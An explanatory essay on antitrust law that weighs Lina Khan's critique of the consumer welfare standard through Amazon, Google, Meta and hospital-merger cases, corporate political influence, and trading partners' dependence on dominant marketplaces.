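The Court insisted on recoupment because buyers benefit from below-cost prices if the predator never recovers its losses. In an earlier case, it had also warned that mistaken verdicts would deter firms from honest price cuts. Khan reports that plaintiffs have brought and won far fewer predatory pricing cases since 1993. Courts may be missing real predation, or weak cases may have disappeared, although she also cites research showing that dominant firms in several industries have used predatory pricing.

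Khan replies that a company like Amazon can recover its losses where courts do not look. Suppose the firm in the example also runs a marketplace where other merchants sell 20 million items a year. If it raises their fees by ten cents an item, it recovers the $4 million in two years, or slightly longer with interest, and the product it discounted can stay at $10. Her real example is the publisher Hachette, which Amazon asked to pay for services as basic as a pre-order button. Amazon also reportedly raised its prices for scholarly and small-press books in 2013. By one count it changed prices more than 2.5 million times a day, so an outsider might never notice a small increase. Amazon could make increases even harder to notice by charging each customer a different price, though Khan had no public evidence that it did.

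She therefore wants courts to stop requiring proof of recoupment in cases against dominant platforms, which she suggests might mean those with more than 40 percent of a market. Courts would presume that such a platform's below-cost prices were predatory unless the platform had a good business reason for them.

Khan's critics answer that some businesses permanently sell to one group below cost because another group pays. Economists say these businesses operate in two-sided markets. A newspaper may charge readers less than the cost of printing because more readers attract more advertisers, and it can do so without driving any rival out of business. An online marketplace that loses $2 on a shopper and earns $2 from the merchant covers its costs from the first day. Khan might call the merchant's $2 recoupment, but the company has no earlier loss to recoup. Her presumption could push the company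 to charge shoppers more.

The critics are right that a fee on merchants proves nothing by itself. But by the same reasoning, a court should add up what merchants and shoppers pay. If their combined payments were below cost while the firm had rivals, and are above the competitive level now that the rivals are gone, the firm has recouped its losses. A court can consider this under the consumer welfare standard. In *Brooke Group*, Liggett argued that losses on discounted generic cigarettes would be recouped through branded ones, and the Court rejected the claim because the evidence was weak. The main obstacle is proof, since a plaintiff would have to estimate what merchants' fees would be in a competitive market.

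Khan's evidence does not establish that Amazon recouped its losses in this way. When Amazon began to report steady profits, most of them came from renting out computing power, a business that did not depend on overcharging the people who had bought cheap diapers. In early 2016, this cloud computing business produced 67 percent of Amazon's operating income from less than a tenth of its revenue.

### A floor under online prices

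The FTC sued Amazon in 2023, when Khan was its chair. The agency accuses Amazon of creating an artificial floor under prices in online retail, as Koenig reported in *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial* (2026). A reader of Khan's article might have expected a case about prices that were too low.

California brought a parallel case in 2022, and the California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* (2026) explains how such a floor would work. The state says that merchants on Amazon must agree not to charge less on other sites, in some cases including their own. If they charge less, Amazon can remove the "Add to Cart" and "Buy Now" buttons from their listings. Suppose a merchant wants $14 from each sale and pays Amazon $6 in fees, so she charges $20. Another site would take $2, so she could sell there for $16. But she would lose most of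 her Amazon sales without the buttons, so she charges $20 on both sites. The other site cannot use its lower fee to attract shoppers, and Amazon has little reason to reduce its own.

The FTC also alleges that Amazon used an algorithm called Project Nessie to identify products on which other shops would follow its price increases, and that this cost the public more than $1 billion. According to PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case*, Amazon says the FTC "grossly mischaracterizes" the tool, which it stopped using years ago. Amazon says the tool was meant to keep its price matching from driving prices down to unsustainable levels.

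None of this has yet gone to trial. The federal trial is due to start in late March 2027 (Koenig, 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*), and the judge refused in October to postpone it. Amazon has asked him to drop the claims about Project Nessie and about its storage and delivery service (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*), and the FTC opposes the request.

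The main allegations concern prices that are too high, so a judge who cared only about shoppers could rule for the FTC. This counts against the strongest form of Khan's thesis, that a test based on price and output cannot detect the harms Amazon threatens. It is more compatible with her complaint about timing, since the FTC sued more than a decade after the diaper price war. If the allegations are true, Amazon may also be charging more to customers it first won with discounts, partly through merchants' fees. But the FTC does not have to prove a link between the discounts and the later charges, and winning would not show that the discounts were unlawful. The case also does not show which harms Khan considered most serious, because government lawyers choose claims that judges are likely to accept.

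### Free products

People who use Google's search engine or Facebook pay nothing, so a company with market power would have to hurt them in other ways, such as worse results or less privacy. In principle the standard covers this. A user who would pay $2 a month to get rid of the advertising added to a free service is about as badly off as if the service had started charging her $2 a month. The federal merger guidelines of 2010 included lower quality and less innovation among the harms a merger can cause. By one count that Khan cites, the FTC alleged harm to innovation in about a third of its merger cases over the previous decade. She adds that such concerns seldom lead to an investigation outside mergers, because price is easier to measure.

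Privacy is hard to value because many users do not know what a company collects about them, and because the same data can improve the recommendations they receive. Lost innovation is even harder to value because the product was never made. Khan describes a letter in which a group of authors told the Justice Department that Amazon's fees had led publishers to bring out fewer titles and rely more on celebrities. She counts this as an injury to readers, and it would be one if it happened. But the authors were not neutral, and readers cannot identify books that were never written.

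The Google case shows that a court can sometimes consider harms that price misses. In 2024 a federal judge ruled that Google had broken antitrust law by paying to be the default search engine on iPhones. Searchers had not paid a higher price, but the judge could examine how the payments kept rivals from reaching them. MacRumors' *Google Appeals Antitrust Ruling* (2026) summarizes Google's response that Apple chose the better product and that nobody has shown users would have picked a rival without the payments. Google has a point, because the payments harmed no one if everybody would have chosen Google anyway. But a rival that never had many users cannot easily show how good it would have become with them, so strictly requiring such proof would favor whichever company gained many users first.

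The judge ordered Google to share search data and search results with competitors. He banned exclusive contracts but let Google keep paying Apple and keep its Chrome browser. The orders took effect in February 2026, but by late October the judge was worried about delays in carrying them out, according to Koenig's *Google Search Judge 'Increasingly Concerned' By Fix Delays* (2026). The Justice Department has asked the appeals court to consider banning the payments, according to Perlman's *Enforcers Defend Google Search Win, Seek Payment Ban* (2026).

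By contrast, the FTC lost its case against Meta, which it brought in 2020 over the company's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. In November 2025 Judge James Boasberg ruled that Meta has no monopoly because it competes with TikTok and YouTube. Gulf News reported in *Monopoly case* that the court cited figures showing that Americans spend only 17 percent of their Facebook time and 7 percent of their Instagram time looking at friends' posts. They spend most of their time on both apps watching short videos from strangers.

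The lack of a price causes the most trouble when courts decide which products compete with each other. Courts commonly ask how many customers would leave if the price went up by, say, 5 percent. With a free product they need another measure, and time spent is an imperfect substitute. Someone who spends three minutes on her sister's photos and forty on strangers' videos may still care more about the photos, which she cannot get from TikTok. But Boasberg's reasoning has some merit. If Meta filled its apps with advertising, people who mainly watch videos could easily leave, and that limits what Meta can do to its other users.

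The FTC argues on appeal that Boasberg should have asked whether Meta had a monopoly when the agency sued, rather than when the case came to trial (Koenig, *FTC Tells DC Circ. That Meta Monopoly Judge Botched Timing*, 2026). Meta answers that the competition it faces now is what matters. If Meta is right, a company could buy a promising rival, enjoy several years of weak competition, and escape liability because a new competitor such as TikTok later emerged. Yet it would be odd to break up a company today for a monopoly it has already lost. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., will hear the Google and Meta appeals in January 2027, according to Perlman's *DC Circ. Tees Up Google, Meta Cases For January Arguments* (2026).

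### Hospital mergers and nurses' pay

When two hospitals in the same town merge, a nurse who is unhappy with her pay may have nowhere else nearby to use her training. Prager and Schmitt (2021), in *Employer Consolidation and Wages*, studied whether such mergers slow wage growth. They compared wage growth in areas with and without a hospital merger, using a decade of mergers. This difference-in-differences method measures how the gap between the two groups changes after a merger, so it removes the effect of anything that affects both groups equally, such as a national shortage of nurses. They also divided the mergers into four groups by how much each increased the concentration of local employers, and estimated the effects separately for different kinds of workers.

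Prager and Schmitt found slower wage growth only when the merger greatly increased concentration and the workers had industry-specific skills. In all other cases, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. LaPointe's *Hospital Mergers Slow Wage Growth for Skilled Workers, Nurses* reports estimates from an earlier version of the study, in which annual wage growth was 1.7 percentage points slower for nursing and pharmacy workers and 1.1 points slower for skilled workers outside the health professions. A nurse whose pay would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year would earn about 6 percent less after four years of such a slowdown.

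Hospital mergers might also hold down pay in other ways, for example by bringing in stricter managers. Prager and Schmitt checked for this by looking at mergers between hospitals in different labor markets, which can bring new management without reducing the number of local employers. Wage growth did not slow after those mergers. After the mergers that did reduce workers' options, wage growth slowed less where unions were strong. Both results suggest that monopsony caused the slowdown. The study also suggests that most hospital mergers have little effect on wages, so it does not support blocking all of them to protect workers.

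Hovenkamp's argument that higher output also helps workers is stronger for hospitals than for the one-employer town, where firms elsewhere made up for the lost output. Patients usually cannot get care from a distant city, so a hospital that hires fewer nurses to hold down wages has to treat fewer people or treat them less well.

But output falls in these examples only because the employer pays everyone the same wage. In the one-employer town, competing firms would have hired 30 people at a wage of 40. Some of them would have accepted little more than 10, and together the 30 would have earned 450 more than the least they would have accepted. Suppose the lone employer could find out the lowest wage each worker would accept and paid exactly that. It would hire all 30 and produce as much as competing firms would have, so a court that looked only at output would find nothing wrong, even though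 the workers' 450 would go to the employer. No real employer knows this much, but one that negotiates pay person by person can come closer to paying each worker the least they would accept.

### How far a broad reading can stretch

Judges could count most of these harms without changing the aim of the law. Worse search results and products that never appear hurt buyers, so the difficulty is finding evidence of the harm. If "consumer" covers all of a defendant's trading partners, underpaid nurses and merchants who pay inflated fees count too.

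The broad reading is less helpful when these groups want different things. Suppose a merged hospital saves $10 million by holding down nurses' pay and passes $6 million of it on to patients. Patients gain at the nurses' expense, and calling both groups consumers gives a judge no way to choose between them. Hovenkamp would presumably ask whether the hospital treats more patients than before. A judge could decide the case that way, but nurses may reasonably wonder why their pay should depend on how many patients the hospital treats.

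Other losses do not fit even the broad reading. Khan's list of harms includes fewer new businesses, less local ownership, and "outsized political and economic control in the hands of a few". A shopkeeper who closes because Amazon sells the same goods for less has lost to the kind of competition the standard is meant to encourage. She was Amazon's rival, not its trading partner, and a court that protected her would be returning to *Brown Shoe*. A merchant who could not survive without Amazon but pays it a fair fee has not been overcharged, even if that dependence worries her. The standard also does not count any influence Amazon gains over legislators.

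## Political influence as a harm

Even read broadly, the consumer welfare standard leaves out political influence, which is a firm's ability to shape laws, enforcement or public debate in its favor. Many critics of the standard believe that this influence grows in a cycle. A firm with few competitors earns high profits and spends some of them on getting favorable rules, which then protect its profits. If they are right, a merger that nobody expects to raise prices at first can still do lasting damage, because the firm may later obtain a law or a lenient regulator that lets it charge more.

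Concern about corporate political influence was already present in the debates on the Sherman Act, when Senator George Hoar called the great monopolies "a menace to republican institutions themselves", according to Glick (2022) in *An Economic Defense of Multiple Antitrust Goals*. Glick thinks the consumer welfare standard can account for workers' losses, but that no version of it can account for damage to democracy. Hovenkamp (2026), in *Antitrust Policy After Trump*, reads the history differently, arguing that Congress could have regulated corporate power or controlled high prices, and chose only to control prices.

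### How profit could buy favorable rules

In a 2017 paper that ProMarket summarizes, the economist Luigi Zingales calls the cycle the Medici vicious circle, after the banking family that came to rule Florence. He thinks firms in highly competitive markets have little to do with politics because they earn no excess profit to spend on it, and because each firm is so small that its share of the benefit is usually less than the cost. A firm in a concentrated market has excess profit to spend and gets enough of the benefit to make political spending worthwhile.

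The market from the first section, where demand is P = 100 − Q and a unit costs 40 to make, can illustrate the motive for lobbying. Suppose 10 of that 40 pays for filters that the law requires on factory chimneys. If Congress repealed the law, the monopolist's profit would rise from 900 to 1,225, so it would be willing to pay lobbyists up to 325 to get the repeal. If ten firms shared the market and kept the monopoly price, each would gain only 32.50 and might hope that another would pay. If the firms competed, they would gain nothing, because the price would fall from 40 to 30 and buyers would get all the savings. *Political Power and Market Power* (Cowgill, Prat and Valletti, 2025) calls this last effect rent dissipation. People living near the factories would lose the filters' protection in each case, but the monopolist has the strongest reason to pay for the repeal.

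A company can have political influence without spending money on it. When an online store employs people at its warehouses, legislators in those counties know that it could move the jobs elsewhere, so it may not have to threaten to leave. If fifty firms employed the same people, no single firm could frighten the legislators by threatening to leave. The firms might still make the same demand together if a proposed law would hurt all of them.

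A company can also gain influence by owning news media. Pitofsky (1979), in *The Political Content of Antitrust*, imagined a wealthy family buying the leading newspaper in each of the twenty largest American cities. Few readers choose between a Boston paper and a Houston one, so the purchases might not raise prices. But the family could decide what much of the country read about a politician. Pitofsky thought Congress might pass a special law against this, but he wanted judges to be able to use the Sherman Act if the bill stalled in committee.

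Pitofsky thought that economic goals should come first and political concerns second, and that a firm should keep a monopoly it had won purely by being efficient. He also rejected protecting small firms from competition and using antitrust to redistribute income. He wanted a "tilt" against concentrated power. For example, judges could refuse to accept doubtful claims of cost savings as a reason to approve a merger. This gives judges less freedom than a general instruction to protect democracy would, but Pitofsky did not say how serious the political danger must be to outweigh a real saving. He admitted that critics who called his political values vague had a point.

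### Lobbying after mergers

American lobbyists have to report who pays them, how much, and which issues they lobby on, so economists can check whether firms lobby more after they merge. Cowgill and colleagues combined these reports with data on mergers and campaign contributions from 1999 to 2017, and analyzed them in two ways. The first, an event study, follows firms' lobbying in the years before and after a merger. It assumes that the exact timing of the merger is largely random after accounting for slower trends. The second, a differential exposure design, compares firms whose existing characteristics made them more or less exposed to mergers.

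With both methods, Cowgill and colleagues found large and lasting increases. Merging firms spent 15 to 35 percent more on lobbying, or an extra $70,000 to $180,000 a year for a typical firm. Firms that had mostly stayed out of politics became more likely to hire their own lobbyists or to set up a political action committee, which raises money for candidates. The effects were greatest among large firms and in already concentrated industries, and were particularly strong when the merging firms had been direct competitors. Trade associations, which lobby for whole industries, often became more active too. In the 2024 version of the paper, the evidence on campaign contributions was weaker.

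This is good evidence for the first half of the cycle, partly because the result could have gone the other way. In a 2023 version, Cowgill and colleagues explained that a merger could in theory reduce lobbying, since two firms that had each paid lobbyists to ask for the same rule might need only one team after merging. But the amounts are modest. The estimates imply that a typical merging firm had been spending about half a million dollars a year on lobbying, and it is not obvious that another $100,000 would change a law. The expectation of new regulation might also lead a firm both to merge and to hire lobbyists, in which case the merger would not have caused the lobbying. And the study measures what firms spent, which may differ greatly from the influence they gained.

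There is less evidence for the second half of the cycle, in which influence leads back to market power. *Political Activism and Market Power* (Ferracuti, Michaely and Wellman, 2025) found that politically active firms gained market power when government policy was especially uncertain, and that the gains lasted. It suggests that these firms made relatively large investments during the uncertain periods. A firm might invest more at such times because its lobbyists had a better idea of which policies were coming, even if they had not changed any.

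### When small firms lobby

Some people object that breaking up large firms would not reduce their political power, because small firms can form an association and lobby just as well. Pitofsky answered in 1979 that there were hardly any data on this. He expected large groups to do worse, because cartels with many members are hard to hold together. The comparison is imperfect, because a cartel member can profit by secretly undercutting the agreed price, but a foreign competitor cannot secretly undercut a tariff that customs officers collect. Even so, small firms have a reason to let others pay for the lobbying.

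Bombardini and Trebbi (2011), in *Competition and Political Organization*, later collected some of the missing data. They calculated how much of each industry's spending on American trade policy lobbying from 1999 to 2001 came from individual firms rather than trade associations. Firms did more of the lobbying themselves in industries where the four largest companies made more of the output, and also in industries where buyers could not easily replace one company's product with another's. The underlying tendency to lobby alone was 18 to 28 percentage points higher in those industries, but the difference in actual shares was only about 4 to 6 points because a share cannot go below zero or above 100 percent.

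Their explanation depends on whether a firm can profit from a tariff on its own product alone. Suppose two American companies make nearly identical shoes, and each competes with a foreign copy of its own model. If only one company gets a tariff, it cannot raise its price much because customers will buy the other company's shoes. Both do better if they lobby together for a tariff on all shoes. But if one company makes ski boots and the other makes sandals, each can profit from its own tariff, and neither has much reason to help pay for the other's lobbying.

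Bombardini and Trebbi also report that a 2009 version of their paper found that industries lobbying through associations got more protection from imports than industries whose firms mostly lobbied alone. They did not explain why. The finding is hard to reconcile with the view that competition keeps business out of politics, because the more competitive industries were better organized and apparently more successful. Competition can even cause lobbying. In *Lobbying Behind the Frontier*, Bombardini, Cutinelli-Rendina and Trebbi found that American firms spent more on lobbying when competition from Chinese imports grew, and that most of the increase came from firms with less advanced technology.

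I think the claim about concentration survives in a narrower form.

A trade association has to lobby for something that helps most of its members, such as a tariff on all shoes, while a dominant firm can lobby for a rule that hurts its rivals or for approval of its next merger. Breaking up the firm would make such favors for a single firm less likely, but it might not affect tariffs.

### A cycle that limits itself

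*Market Competition and Political Influence* (Callander, Foarta and Sugaya, 2022) presents a formal model in which market power and political power reinforce each other, but only up to a point. Two firms compete year after year, and the leader has better technology and therefore lower costs. A self-interested policymaker can set a technical standard that only the leader meets, which shuts the other firm out. The leader then earns a monopoly profit and gives the policymaker a share of the gain.

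Suppose the leading firm would earn 60 in competition and 100 with protection. Protection is worth 40 to the firm, and the policymaker might collect half of that. If better technology raises those earnings to 100 and 110, protection is worth only 10, so the policymaker can collect at most 10. The policymaker therefore stops protecting a leader that gets too far ahead, hoping the other firm will catch up and make protection valuable again.

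In Callander and colleagues' model, the leading firm stops improving its technology when one more improvement would lead the policymaker to withdraw its protection. The market ends up with a protected monopoly and stagnant technology, which is never better than it would have been under permanent protection and is usually worse. If a firm that has been shut out for long enough leaves the market for good, the policymaker has less to threaten the leader with, so the leader invests more, although it still ends up with a monopoly.

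The model has no voters or judges, and it does not show that real policymakers behave this way. It is useful mainly because its policymaker also has power and wants the firm to keep needing protection. It also implies that a firm may pay less for influence as it becomes more dominant. A small lobbying budget could therefore mean that a company has little influence, or that it is too strong to need any.

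### The fear of dictatorship

Pitofsky worried that an economy dominated by a few giant corporations could help a totalitarian regime take power during a crisis, a fear he attributed to Congress when it strengthened merger law in 1950. Even without a crisis, he expected the government to eventually take control of such companies, because the public would not leave them unaccountable.

The usual example is Nazi Germany, where cartels and huge combines dominated much of industry. Crane's *Fascism and Monopoly* (2020) describes a long dispute between advocates of stronger antitrust enforcement, who say that monopolies and cartels helped bring Hitler to power, and skeptics, who answer that most of German big business opposed him during the crucial years of his rise. Even if the skeptics are right, concentration may have mattered after 1933, since a dictator can give orders to one chemical company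 more easily than to hundreds. But that would illustrate the danger of the state taking over companies, not of companies gaining power over the state, as in the profit and influence cycle.

Pitofsky conceded that nobody could prove that concentration endangers democracy. He pointed out that democracies almost always have market economies and that totalitarian regimes almost always do not. This comparison does not help much with antitrust, because a judge in a merger case chooses between a more and a less concentrated market economy.

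### One owner for CBS and CNN

Paramount Skydance's purchase of Warner Bros. Discovery raised a question like the one about Pitofsky's newspaper family. The $110 billion deal, completed on October 6, 2026, put CBS and CNN under one owner. Skadden's *Quarterly Antitrust Agenda* (2026) reports that the Justice Department closed its investigation in June, saying that the merger was unlikely to harm competition or consumers in streaming, traditional television, theatrical films or the market for creative labor. That list covers workers as well as viewers, but not the effect on public debate of two major news organizations having the same owner.

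Twelve states sued to block the merger in July, alleging that it would harm competition in the distribution of films to theaters and the licensing of basic cable channels. They settled in September. Paramount promised to release 30 films a year in theaters. If it falls short, it faces financial penalties and may have to sell some assets. It also agreed to an independent editorial board for CBS and CNN, made up solely of journalists.

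The editorial board has little to do with the harms the states alleged. If cable companies pay too much for a package of channels, a board of journalists cannot lower the price. The states seem to have used an economic lawsuit to get a remedy for a political problem. Critics of the consumer welfare standard can take this as a sign that the standard leaves out something people care about. Its defenders can reply that officials used the threat of a lawsuit to change how news organizations are run, without having to prove in court that anything was wrong.

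A defender might also say that the standard already covers biased news, because biased news is a worse product. That is true for viewers who want accurate reporting and stop getting it, but many viewers may enjoy coverage that favors their own side. If they do, the harm falls on other citizens, who have to live under the government those viewers help elect.

Officials may use merger conditions for their own ends. One possible example is the FTC's condition about publishers' political views in the merger of the advertising companies Omnicom and IPG. The Federal Bar Association's *Antitrust Trends* (2026) reports that the FTC's chairman was concerned about possible collusion to boycott conservative publishers. *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly of Trump Antitrust* (2026), by the American Economic Liberties Project, an anti-monopoly group, describes the same condition as an apparent favor to Elon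 Musk.

Britain kept the question about competition separate from the question about news. Its competition authority cleared the Paramount deal, and the company separately gave the culture secretary binding assurances, including some about the editorial independence of Channel 5 News. This still leaves the decision about news to a politician, but the public can at least see who is responsible for it.

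### Hewlett Packard Enterprise and Juniper

In early 2025 the Justice Department sued to stop Hewlett Packard Enterprise from buying Juniper Networks. The two companies were the second- and third-largest American suppliers of wireless networks for large organizations, behind Cisco. The department later settled and let the merger go ahead. The Federal Bar Association describes reports that career staff in the Antitrust Division initially opposed a settlement, but that the attorney general's office overruled the division after meetings with political staff. No career attorney from the division signed the final agreement.

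Hovenkamp writes that aggressive lobbying of the White House in this case led to dissatisfaction with Gail Slater, the head of the division, who was eventually forced out. The American Economic Liberties Project also says she lost her job in a feud over corporate lobbying, and it accuses the administration of using merger law to extract political favors.

Critics of big companies see the case as proof of corporate influence. If the reports are accurate, a company used its influence to get a merger approved, which fits the second half of the cycle well. The case fits the first half less well, because Hewlett Packard Enterprise was not the leading firm in this market and none of these accounts links its lobbying money to monopoly profits. A large company with ordinary profits can also afford good lobbyists. A policy aimed only at market power would not have changed that, though a policy aimed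 at size might have.

Defenders of a narrow standard see the case as a warning about political discretion. Hovenkamp believes that interest-group politics should play no part in antitrust enforcement. He also criticizes the Biden administration for protecting smaller and less innovative firms from their competitors, although he considers its approach more principled than Trump's. If the law required officials to consider democracy or fairness, they could justify almost any settlement. The policymaker in Callander and colleagues' model would benefit from the extra discretion because firms would have more to pay for.

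This is a serious argument for keeping the test narrow, but the courts already used a consumer welfare test, and it did not prevent the settlement. A price test constrains judges more than it constrains officials, who can settle a case before a judge decides whether the merger would raise prices. A narrow test may still make interference easier to notice, because outsiders can compare the settlement with the harm the department originally alleged.

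Having a second enforcer seems to have helped more in the case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. The Justice Department settled mid-trial in March 2026, after meetings and calls with the White House counsel's office. Live Nation agreed to give up 13 amphitheaters, change some of its practices and set up a fund of about $18.6 million for participating states. More than 30 states continued the case without the department, and a jury unanimously found for them on every count. The states have asked the court to undo the 2010 merger of Live Nation and Ticketmaster.

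Similarly, eight states sued to block Nexstar's purchase of Tegna, which owns local television stations. The Justice Department reportedly cleared the deal without conditions the next day, but a court later barred the companies from combining any further while the case continued. State attorneys general are also politicians, and some will have their own favorites. But a company that wants to avoid a lawsuit has a harder time persuading dozens of them than one White House.

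### Remedies and measurements

Hovenkamp calls worries about corporate political power legitimate, but points out that neither the antitrust statutes nor the case law provides any way to measure such power, and that many other laws govern corporations. One advantage of campaign finance and lobbying laws over antitrust is that they can apply to every organization that seeks influence, including trade associations and companies that do not dominate any market.

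Antitrust has an advantage where influence does not depend on donations or lobbyists. A limit on campaign spending would not have affected Pitofsky's newspaper family, or the employer that a county depends on. Regulators can also use merger law before a company becomes powerful enough to block other reforms. The best policy probably uses both antitrust and other laws, with antitrust confined to mergers that would greatly increase influence the other laws cannot reach. *The Chicago School and the Forgotten Political Dimension of Antitrust Law* argues that judges could weigh political considerations predictably, and that some of the Chicago School's founders shared these concerns. But judges would still need to know which factors to consider.

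Lobbying spending is the easiest form of political influence to measure, because lobbyists have to disclose it. Bombardini and Trebbi report more than $2.59 billion of lobbying in 2006, compared with $345 million in contributions to congressional candidates over the 2005–2006 election cycle. But spending does not reflect the influence of a large employer's unspoken threat to leave or an owner's control over a news channel. Firms could also move their lobbying into trade associations if judges counted lobbying spending against a merger.

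Data on access, such as private meetings with officials, would have been more informative in the Live Nation case, where contacts with the White House mattered more than any annual spending total. But access is hard to interpret, because officials have good reasons to meet the companies they regulate and many meetings change nothing.

The change in policy matters most, but measuring it requires knowing what officials would have done without the pressure. The Hewlett Packard Enterprise case is unusual because the staff's reported opposition gives some idea of what that would have been. But the staff could have been wrong. When two suppliers of coatings for medical devices sought to merge, the FTC rejected their proposed remedy as inadequate, and a federal court found it sufficient. A gap between the staff's advice and the final decision is therefore only a rough sign of influence. It also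 appears too late to help a judge decide whether to allow a merger, because the judge would have to predict the company's future influence. Equitable Growth's *New research suggests connections between market concentration and the exercise of political power* notes that enforcers can use qualitative evidence as well as numbers. Such evidence might include a company's plans for what it would ask of the government after the merger.

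## Dependence and control over the terms of trade

A merchant who makes most of her sales on one online marketplace cannot easily refuse if it asks for higher fees, even if its fees are fair today. Legislators are in a similar position with a large employer, because their districts would lose jobs if it left. Critics of the consumer welfare standard object to the merchant's dependence, meaning what she would lose if the marketplace dropped her and she had to use her next best option. They also object to the marketplace's ability to write the rules under which she and her rivals sell.

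### Power as the other side's dependence

In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Emerson (1962) defined A's power over B as equal to B's dependence on A. B depends on A more when B cares more about something A can provide, and less when B can get it elsewhere. Because someone may dominate one neighbor and take orders from another, he thought it meant little to call a person powerful without saying over whom.

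Emerson did not specify how to measure dependence. For a business, the obvious measure is the difference between what it earns now and what it would earn from its next best option.

Suppose a seller earns $100 a week from phone cases on a large general marketplace and another $100 from accordion parts on a small marketplace for musicians. She could sell the phone cases on plenty of other sites. Her accordion customers know her only through years of reviews on the musicians' site, and she could not take those reviews with her if she left.

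| | General marketplace | Musicians' marketplace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Share of its market | 60% | 15% |
| Seller's earnings there | $100 | $100 |
| Her next best option | $95 | $20 |
| Her dependence | $5 | $80 |

The seller would do better to leave the general marketplace if it took more than $5 a week from her, but the musicians' marketplace could take up to $80. A regulator who went by market share would worry more about the general marketplace, even though the musicians' marketplace could do this seller more harm. Market share may still indicate how many people a company could hurt. If a million sellers each depend on the general marketplace for $5 a week, it could take $5 million a week from them, while the musicians' marketplace could take only $80,000 from a thousand sellers who each depend on it for $80.

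A marketplace can take most of a seller's profit without changing the price her customers pay. Suppose a seller makes ten accordion parts a week for $5 each and sells them for $15, earning $100. If each $1 increase in price loses her one sale and each $1 cut gains her one, she would earn only $99 at $14 or $16. A flat weekly fee of $80 would reduce her profit equally at every price, so she would still charge $15 and would keep $20. If the marketplace instead took $8 from each sale, each part would in effect cost her $13, and her best price would rise to $19. She would then sell six parts and keep $36. A test based on consumer prices would detect the per-sale fee but not the flat fee, even though the flat fee takes more from her.

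The marketplace could also demand something other than money. Emerson defined power as the amount of resistance a person could overcome, and he did not limit it to one kind of demand. He gave the example of someone who goes along with a crime because he depends on the other person for love and respect. A company can likewise turn dependence into political influence. A marketplace might ask sellers to sign a letter opposing a new law, and a seller would have reason to agree if refusing could cost her $80 a week.

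Dependence is usually mutual. If the musicians' marketplace makes $10 a week from the seller and would make $9 from her replacement, it would lose $1 a week without her, while she would lose $80 without it. Emerson called the difference between these losses, here $79, a power advantage. Two companies that would each lose $80 have no advantage over each other, but he pointed out that each can still put a lot of pressure on the other.

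The $20 is the hardest number to find because the seller has not tried her next best option. It also depends on how long she has to adjust, so an estimate of dependence has to specify a period. She might earn $20 in her first week away from the musicians' site and $70 after a year of building her own site.

### Laws against abusing dependence

Several countries have laws that apply this idea. German law restricts firms with "relative market power", which a firm has when a trading partner lacks sufficient and reasonable alternatives to dealing with it. According to Haucap, Kerber and colleagues (2019), the test concerns the imbalance between two specific firms and does not require either to dominate a market. Switzerland's *Cartel Act* has a similar definition, which covers dependence on buyers as well as suppliers. Under either law, a marketplace with a 15 percent market share could have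 relative market power over the accordion seller.

Japan prohibits the abuse of a superior bargaining position. A firm has such a position if losing its business would hurt a trading partner so badly that the partner would accept very unfavorable terms. A typical abuse is a retailer making its suppliers take back unsold goods or send staff to work in its shops at no charge.

In France, the competition authority has to prove that one firm depended economically on another, that the stronger firm abused this dependence, and that the abuse could affect competition. In 2020 it applied this test to Apple's treatment of its premium resellers, independent shops that specialized in Apple products and competed with Apple's own stores. Their contracts required them to sell almost nothing but Apple goods, which made switching to another supplier difficult. The authority found that Apple had left them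 short of new products while its own stores had stock, and had kept them uncertain about their discounts. It fined Apple about €1.1 billion for this and other practices, and an appeal court reduced the total to about €372 million in 2022.

None of these laws forbids dependence itself, so courts have to decide which terms are abusive. A judge who knows that a marketplace could take $80 from a seller still does not know whether $30 is a fair price for its services. The Apple case was easier in this respect, because the authority could compare how Apple supplied the resellers with how it supplied its own stores.

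### Companies that set the rules

Structural control is the ability to set the rules under which others trade or compete. In *Market Structure and Political Law*, Teachout and Khan (2014) compare companies that have such control to governments, which set policy, regulate markets and tax. They add a catchall category, "dominance," named after Brandeis's use of the term, for other political effects. They write that Bank of America and Exxon govern people's lives in a way that a local ice cream store does not. They want lawmakers to recognize this as political power because doing so would give lawmakers more legal tools to deal with it.

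Comparing a company to a government is more convincing when the people subject to its rules would find it hard to leave. An online marketplace resembles a government in that it decides what people may sell and how quickly they must ship it, suspends those who break its rules, and takes a cut of each sale. But a farmers' market also has rules and charges for its stalls, and shoppers would trust it less if it let people sell spoiled food. A farmer who dislikes the rules can usually go to another market. Structural control is therefore worrying partly because sellers depend on the company that has it.

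A marketplace can move thousands of dollars in sales from one seller to another by changing how it ranks products, without cutting off either seller. Its rules may also affect people who never use it. The newmoney article *Amazon στο στόχαστρο της ΕΕ για πιθανές πρακτικές που επηρεάζουν τις τιμές*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes an early European inquiry into whether Amazon penalizes merchants for charging less elsewhere, as California alleges. One merchant said that such penalties let Amazon influence prices across the whole internet. Amazon says that sellers can set their own prices on other sites without losing their chance to be the featured offer.

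### Marketplaces that compete with their sellers

A company that runs a marketplace and also sells on it has a conflict of interest. Suppose it can put one of two lamps at the top of the search results, and shoppers buy only what they see there. If it promotes an independent seller's lamp, ten out of every 100 shoppers will buy it, and the company will collect a $3 fee on each sale, or $30 in total. If it promotes its own lamp, only seven will buy it, but the company will make $5 on each, or $35. It therefore earns more by promoting the less popular lamp. If only five shoppers would buy its own lamp, it would make $25 and would earn more by promoting the independent seller's. The conflict of interest gives the company a reason to check whether favoring its own product is more profitable, which is not always the case.

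For *Self-Preferencing at Amazon*, Farronato, Fradkin and MacKay (2023) had volunteers install a browser extension that recorded their searches. Amazon's own brands ranked higher than other products with similar observable characteristics. The boost was 30 to 60 percent as large as the one sponsored products received.

The most extensive evidence comes from Waldfogel's *Amazon Self-preferencing in the Shadow of the Digital Markets Act* (2024), which covers more than 8 million search results from 22 Amazon sites. After he accounted for basic product characteristics, Amazon's products ranked 24 positions better on average. Because shoppers might like familiar brands, he also calculated the gap for 142 other popular brands. Amazon's gap was large by comparison.

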